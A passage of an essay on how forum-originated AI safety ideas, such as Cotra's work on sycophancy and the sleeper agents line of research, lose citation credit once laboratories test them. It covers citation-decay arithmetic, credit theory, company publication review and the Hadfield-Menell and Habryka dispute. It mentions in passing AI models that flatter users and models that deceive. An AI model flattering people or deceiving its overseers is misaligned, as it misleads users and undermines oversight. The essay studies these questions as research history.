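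*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) lost an author in a different way, by leaving out arXiv preprints. The study covers co-authorship in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and finds that 83.1% of collaborations stay within either AI safety or AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because they haven't been peer reviewed, many later appear at conferences and would be counted twice, and searching all of arXiv was impractical. These are good reasons for a study of collaboration, which needs a clearly defined set of papers.

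They read more widely themselves. To explain the difference between outer and inner alignment, they cite the post "Outer vs. inner misalignment: Three framings". Their reference gives the title, year and web address, but lists the author as "Alignment Forum". Richard Ngo wrote the post and published it on 6 July 2022, and his username appears directly under the title. Citation counts organised by author won't credit Ngo for this reference, although a reader who follows the link will find him at once.

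Roytburg and Miller do not seem to have singled out forum writers. The same reference list names the journal *Frontiers in Human Dynamics* as the author of an article it published, and credits McKinsey & Company and Google Research for pages on their websites. Someone, or some software, seems to have mistaken the name of the site for the name of the writer. Such errors are easier to correct for journal articles, because indexing software can use the title to match a faulty reference to an official record that lists the authors. A forum post usually has no such record, so the wrong name may stay.

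Both reviews therefore cost forum authors credit for reasons that have little to do with the quality of their work.

### The arithmetic of repeated omission

A reference can disappear even if most authors are careful. Suppose that a share *p* of papers at each step keep the reference to the origin text, and that each paper takes its references from one paper at the step before. After *n* steps, the share that still cites the origin is

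pⁿ

If 90% of papers keep the reference to an idea's origin at each step, 59% still have it after five steps. That falls to 33% if 80% keep it each time, and to 3% if half do. At 80%, most papers have lost the reference by the fourth step, even though no one has done anything worse than shorten a reference list.

Real papers draw on more than one predecessor, which slows the loss considerably. Let *s* be the share of papers at one step that cite the origin. If an author reads *k* of these papers, chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them mentions the origin is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. If the author then keeps the reference with probability *p*, the share at the next step is

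p × [1 − (1 − s)ᵏ]

With *p* at 0.8 and three papers read, the share falls to 80% at the first step and then settles at about 79%, whereas in a single chain it would decline towards zero. Even when authors read several papers, the origin eventually disappears if *p* times *k* is less than 1, as it is when they read three papers and keep the reference 30% of the time.

Lost references can also come back. Carro probably learned of Cotra's essay through a course, and other authors find origin texts on the forums or by searching for the history of a term. Suppose that, in the single chain, 5% of the papers whose predecessor had dropped the origin rediscover it by themselves at each step. With *p* at 0.8, the share then levels off at 20%:

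0.05 / (1 − 0.8 + 0.05) = 0.2

The sycophancy papers depart from the model in a more basic way, because they don't form a long chain. Each of the four that omit Cotra is only one step away from a text that names her. Most of the credit disappeared in a single step, when authors drew on the laboratory papers. Five papers are too few to estimate *p* in any of these formulas.

The value of *p* probably varies between groups of authors. It was close to 1 for the laboratories' own researchers, and it seems to be higher for authors who study a concept than for those who build tests. Authors also tend to read papers like the ones they are writing. Someone who designs a new sycophancy benchmark may well start from a comparison table that omits the essay. A series of test papers could therefore stop citing Cotra entirely, while papers about the meaning of sycophancy continued to cite her.

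## Whether the loss of credit matters

Missing references seem to have done little harm to the best-known forum authors. Evan Hubinger works at Anthropic, and Ajeya Cotra already had ties to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. But authors without such connections may need the citations more. Without a citation, readers may never find the original argument, and academics may come to take their questions mainly from companies. Lost credit could also deepen the distrust between the forums and the universities.

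### Careers and fairness

Universities and grant agencies often look at citations when they compare candidates, so an uncited essay does little for someone who wants an academic post. Forum authors mostly depend on other rewards. Federal agencies have limited interest in alignment research, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, so most organisations in the field turn to donors who worry about advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into such work since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Laboratory jobs also pay well, and the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff is about five times the average doctoral stipend in computer science. A post that leads to a grant or a job may therefore be worth more to its author than a long list of citations.

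Companies can also reward outsiders with access. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), Anthropic gave Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit, employee-level access. Anthropic also provides many mentors for MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers.

These rewards go mostly to people who already have contacts in the field. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his team, told Transformer that an acquaintance is much easier to assess than "a random person from the internet". The Alignment Forum requires new members to have earned "significant trust" from existing ones, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. But a hiring committee that has never heard of the forum will still value a citation.

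The unfairness therefore mainly affects authors who are outside these circles or want to leave them, and people who write under pseudonyms. It may be getting worse. Applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and with so many newcomers competing for the same mentors and funders, a formal record probably matters more than it did when Cotra wrote her essays.

### What credit is for

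Robert Merton argued in 1957 that recognition is the reward scientists receive for originality. He later described a finding as a kind of property that scientists make their own by giving it away, because the people who use it acknowledge where it came from. A forum author whose idea circulates without a name has given the idea away without receiving that acknowledgment.

Philosophers have since asked whether the system helps science as well as scientists. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models from something like a toy construction set. Each chemist has a better chance of success with X-rays. But if they all choose X-rays for that reason, nobody tries the models, and the community fails in cases where only the models would have worked.

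A prize for the discovery can change this. Suppose there are 20 chemists, and the chance that a method succeeds depends on how many of them use it:

X-rays, with n chemists: 0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.2n))

Models, with m chemists: 0.3 × (1 − e^(−0.2m))

Kitcher assumed for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the community's chance of finding the structure is the sum of the two methods' chances. If all 20 chemists use X-rays, that chance is 49%. The best division is 11 on X-rays and nine on models, which gives just under 70%. If each chemist only wants the prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it, a chemist's own chance is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. Chemists will therefore switch from X-rays to models until 14 are on X-rays and six are on models. At that point nobody gains by moving, and the community's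 chance is 68%, close to the best possible even though no chemist was trying to help the others.

The priority rule rewards the first person to make a discovery at the expense of everyone else, however close they were. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) treated any scheme of scientific rewards as a way to allocate resources among research programmes for society's benefit, and argued that the priority rule is especially well suited to this.

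On this view, credit is justified by the work it encourages. Cotra and janus wrote their essays with little prospect of academic citations, so more careful referencing might not produce many more essays from people like them. It could matter more to a doctoral student choosing between devising a new experiment and running one someone else has described. If all the credit goes to whoever runs the experiment, the student has little reason to spend months devising a new one. Kitcher's model cannot show how large this effect is, because his two methods are alternatives, whereas a study needs both an idea and a test.

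Giving every proposal as much credit as its test would create a different problem. Conjectures take little effort, and someone who posts a hundred of them will probably be first with a few that turn out to be true. Testing takes longer and can end with nothing to show. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) makes a related objection, that Kitcher and Strevens' defence of the priority rule depends on strong assumptions about whether other researchers would get the same results if they repeated the work. If first results are often wrong, the rule gives too little reward to people who check them. That is a reason to value the laboratories' experiments, and a stronger reason to value a second team that repeats them.

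The models are also too sensitive to their assumptions to show how much of the credit for sycophancy belongs to Cotra. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg found that slightly weakening two key assumptions leads to qualitatively different behaviour, according to *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a summary of their project.

A looser standard would credit a text according to how much it saved later researchers from having to work out themselves. Cotra would then deserve a lot of credit for the design of the sandwiching experiments, and somewhat less for the idea that human raters reward flattery, which had precursors. Both contributions are large enough to cite.

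### What readers miss

People who know an idea only from the laboratory paper know only the part the laboratory tested. Someone who has read only the sycophancy experiments could take a low sycophancy score as evidence that a model is trustworthy, which is the inference Cotra argues against in her essay. Someone who knows only the sleeper agents paper may think deception requires an attacker.

The comments on a forum post can matter too. Anyone who had read the exchange under Cotra's sandwiching post would see why it mattered that Anthropic showed its participants the correct answers.

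On the other hand, a good paper restates what its readers need, and science would be very slow if everyone had to go back to the first version of every idea. The DeepMind paper on role play probably serves most readers better than *Simulators* does. Many forum posts are rough. One participant in a 2023 discussion, who writes for both journals and forums, thought that referees would quickly demolish much of what forum authors regard as progress. In this person's view, those authors either duplicate work they don't know about or haven't thought their ideas through.

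This reply is convincing for methods, since an engineer who wants to make a chatbot flatter its users less doesn't need Cotra's essay. The reply is weaker for arguments that no experiment has yet replaced, which are also the ones an experimental paper is most likely to shorten. For example, an official who proposes to license models based on their sycophancy scores should read the essay first.

### Company influence on what becomes citable

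If academics mostly learn of forum ideas through company papers, the companies have some control over which ideas reach them. DeepMind and OpenAI began to restrict what their staff could publish around 2022, as they turned their research into products, according to Transformer. A former OpenAI employee, who asked for anonymity for fear of professional retaliation, described the company's review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. He said most of the feedback from outside the research team concerned appearances rather than rigour or merit. The review process also affected which projects people began, since few wanted to spend months on something they might not be able to publish. A former researcher at the company said that claims about how good AI will be faced "a much, much lower bar"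 than claims about its downsides.

This is anonymous testimony about one company, and the article includes no response from OpenAI. The testimony also doesn't fit well with some of the papers in the five cases. Anthropic published findings on its own assistants' sycophancy, and OpenAI published doubts about training with human feedback. A company that published only flattering results would be unlikely to release either. But published papers cannot show what a review process stopped, and alarming results may also have commercial uses. Transformer argues that AI companies warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the responsible people to prevent it.

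*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. Of these, 1,178 dealt with safety or reliability. The companies' work increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, which mostly take place before a product's release. All five forum ideas belong to these areas. Laboratories might not have tested an essay's idea about how a model affects schools or courts after its release.

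The figures describe what companies study and do not establish that universities follow them. More direct evidence comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, which includes the research on sparse autoencoders. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, considers the recent surge of interest "misguided" and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grant-makers associated with them. In a 2024 paper, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave more ordinary reasons why academics had joined in: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Companies can also lose interest after academics have followed them. Google DeepMind has announced that it is pulling back from some of its interpretability work.

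Money, students and access to models thus seem to influence academic research more than reference lists do. Training a frontier model takes more than 100,000 specialised chips, and David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models. Citing Cotra would not change this or get an experiment published after a communications department had blocked it, but it would give academics a way into the subject that no company controls and point them to questions that the laboratories have not chosen to test.

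Some review before publication is reasonable, since a paper on a model's weaknesses could help people exploit them. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* recommends that laboratories set up "Catastrophic Risk Review Boards", whose members would come from the safety and security teams and complete a questionnaire before the laboratory publishes research or shares a model. Such a board would consider whether a paper could help someone cause a disaster, which is a different concern from the one the former OpenAI employee described, that a paper might embarrass the company.

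The same proposal would have laboratories store findings in private repositories with time stamps. A time stamp could later prove who discovered something first, but until then no outsider could use or cite the work. *On Closed Door AI Safety Research*, a LessWrong post, explores a similar compromise, in which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helps laboratories share safety research with one another without fully publishing it. (Its author later regretted recommending that body without more independent checks, partly because the members' full agreement is not public.) Such sharing might save the laboratories from repeating one another's work, but it would also put academics and forum authors further behind.

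### Hadfield-Menell and Habryka on LessWrong

Academics also have complaints about the forums. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI safety researcher at MIT, argued on Twitter that LessWrong seemed designed to keep out people with different intellectual commitments. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the site, disputed this, and the argument continued for days.

Hadfield-Menell first described an economist who had written an early paper on alignment and posted about it on LessWrong. The paper worked out the consequences of an assumption. Readers kept objecting that the assumption was false, although theorists often learn from assumptions they know to be false. As far as Hadfield-Menell knew, the economist never returned to the subject. Habryka asked for a link, but Hadfield-Menell did not want to identify the economist. Habryka said he suspected the story left something out.

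Hadfield-Menell then discussed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, which he developed with Stuart Russell and others. CIRL is a mathematical model of a person and a robot working together towards the person's goals, which the robot has to infer. He had intended it as a precise language for a class of alignment problems. He said that for about ten years, people from the LessWrong community came to his laboratory and to conferences to persuade him that CIRL does not solve alignment, though he had never claimed that it did.

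Habryka replied that hardly any idea had received more attention than CIRL. He counted more than 100 posts and at least 500 comments about it on LessWrong, and he had spent over 50 hours on it himself. He said people had reacted to Russell, who was better known and had publicly presented CIRL as much closer to a solution, and that Hadfield-Menell had apparently never commented on the site to correct them. Hadfield-Menell answered that he had explained himself many times in person, and that he had seen nothing on the site to make him expect better treatment there.

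Lawrence Chan, a former doctoral student at Russell's centre in Berkeley, gave the most useful testimony. He agreed that Russell had described the idea differently and that Hadfield-Menell had not posted about it. But he thought people on LessWrong had engaged with CIRL often, though not very well, and he guessed that the typical commenter had not read the paper. He added that conference referees, and even some people at the Berkeley centre, had also made the mistake of treating CIRL as an algorithm when its author meant it as a framework.

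Hadfield-Menell also gave a written example. A 2018 workshop paper from the alignment community implied that his earlier work did not consider robots with a mistaken model of what people want, but that work had analysed how performance declines in that case. Russell's public statements cannot explain this error, since the workshop paper discussed a specific publication. On the evidence, Habryka was right about how much attention there was, though Hadfield-Menell was right about much of its quality.

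Hadfield-Menell and Habryka's quarrel stemmed from a disagreement about what one has to read to judge an idea. Hadfield-Menell held that a published paper is a fixed object and that critics should address the claims in it. Habryka wanted to use everything available, including books, talks and posts by co-authors. He said he had not understood from the CIRL paper alone what the framework was for, and that a conversation with a colleague during the dispute had helped him see it. His experience suggests that readers can miss something important if they know only the formal paper, while Hadfield-Menell's suggests that informal discussion can replace a careful claim with a cruder one.

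Other participants accused both sides of neglecting sources. Esben Kran said that LessWrong authors had introduced their own notation into 60-year-old fields without understanding the existing work. Arun Jose thought the reverse was far more common, with academics taking up alignment without even a basic literature review, and Hadfield-Menell agreed that many recent arrivals had not studied earlier work. According to Transformer, researchers in language processing similarly complain that newcomers to interpretability "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. A forum author who is annoyed at losing credit to Anthropic may also have failed to credit earlier research, for example in statistics.

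The dispute had little to do with missing citations, so better reference lists would not have prevented it. But it suggests that bad relations can lead to fewer citations. Hadfield-Menell said that such experiences affect how much he cites LessWrong and whether he recommends it to his students. He had also met the opposite prejudice, when many machine-learning researchers engaged only shallowly with his paper because it cited Nick Bostrom.

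The exchange ended badly. Habryka wrote a long summary conceding that Hadfield-Menell's real purpose had received too little attention. Hadfield-Menell declined to read it because it opened with a general point about academia that he had said he did not want to debate, and Habryka insulted him. Even so, Hadfield-Menell said he had had many good conversations with people from LessWrong. Andrew Critch, another researcher who had often argued against misreadings of CIRL, thought the site had become more welcoming.

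### The 2023 argument over academic publishing

In a 2023 LessWrong post, Krueger applied the academic warning "publish or perish" to the forums. He had been urging safety researchers outside universities to submit their work to machine-learning conferences. They gave him three reasons for not doing so, which Transformer also recounts: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. Krueger thought they were overlooking people with valuable expertise whom they had never met. He concluded, perhaps half in jest, that their funding should depend on producing work that academics could read.

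He also offered the cynical explanation that not publishing protects authors from competition, because anyone interested in the subject has to come and ask them, and better-trained competitors stay away. Several readers rejected this. A forum post is free and often easier to read than a paper, so it keeps nobody out. One reader pointed out that authors who only post are more exposed, since academics can take their ideas and the authors will certainly receive fewer citations. Cotra's experience with sycophancy supports this point.

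A commenter who works on neuroscience and AI safety made the best case against Krueger. He thought preparing conference papers would cut some people's research by half or more and push them towards different subjects. He also doubted that papers reach many readers. Neuroscientists had sometimes told him that he might be the first person, apart from collaborators and referees, to read their article closely. He was confident that direct contact had made his own ideas better known than publication would have.

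Another commenter replied that such calculations leave out most of the benefit, which goes to other people. Suppose converting a post into a paper takes 150 hours, about as long as Issa Rice's took, and the paper is worth 60 hours of work to its author. A busy author won't write it. But if the paper would also save 20 other researchers ten hours each, the total benefit would be 260 hours, so the field loses when the paper isn't written.

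That is a good argument for publishing more, but not for Krueger's condition. A funder who requires papers from everyone will also get papers based on posts that nobody needed to convert. Funders would do better to pay for the conversions that seem worthwhile. One participant suggested that someone could work full-time preparing the best forum research for submission, so that each author wouldn't have to learn the rules.

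### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is for later authors to cite both the origin text and the experiment. This credits the essayist, leads readers to the original argument, and reminds academics that the question existed before a company took it up. However, the laboratories' researchers have mostly cited the origin texts already, and later authors dropped the reference anyway. They would be more likely to keep crediting both after reading a sentence such as "Cotra proposed this explanation, and Sharma and colleagues tested it", especially in the abstract, than after seeing two names in one bracket.

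Double citation requires authors to read the essay, and as Hadfield-Menell found, some colleagues may think less of a paper with unorthodox sources. An established laboratory can withstand that more easily than a doctoral student. Requiring authors to find the earliest mention of every idea would also waste time and give credit for vague anticipations. It would be enough to cite a text that supplied a hypothesis, design or definition the paper uses.

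Forum authors who publish preprints themselves make their work easier to find and count, and give academics a version that has not passed through a company's review. They also have to look for earlier work, which should reduce the accidental reinvention that academics complain about. But arXiv's rules keep some outsiders away, and a preprint doesn't guarantee credit. The security survey overlooked the preprint *Risks from Learned Optimization*, for example. The effort is justified only for the few posts that make a lasting argument.

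Laboratories could also invite the origin text's author to join the paper. This would help careers the most, because a co-author's name appears in every complete reference to the paper. The author could also object if the experiment left out an important part of the idea. But someone who only wrote an earlier essay has not done the work that a byline implies, and a citation would be a more accurate way to credit them. Co-authorship could also increase the companies' influence, because an outsider who joins a laboratory's paper may have to accept its publication review, and readers will associate the idea even more closely with the laboratory.

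Forum citation tools would need some programming and occasional maintenance. A button that produces a complete reference would help prevent mistakes such as listing "Alignment Forum" as the author of Richard Ngo's post, and it might encourage a few hesitant academics to cite forum posts. It probably would not have preserved Cotra's credit for sycophancy, since later authors could already have copied a full reference to her work from Sharma and colleagues.

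These measures would do little about publication review. For that, laboratories would have to judge whether a paper is dangerous separately from whether it is embarrassing, and let someone other than the communications staff judge the danger. Relations between the forums and universities depend on habits on both sides. Hadfield-Menell wanted LessWrong to adopt the academic practice of relating new work to what others have already published, and a LessWrong sympathiser who had been questioning him agreed. This would slow forum authors down somewhat, and they value speed, but they could then more reasonably expect academics to cite them in return.
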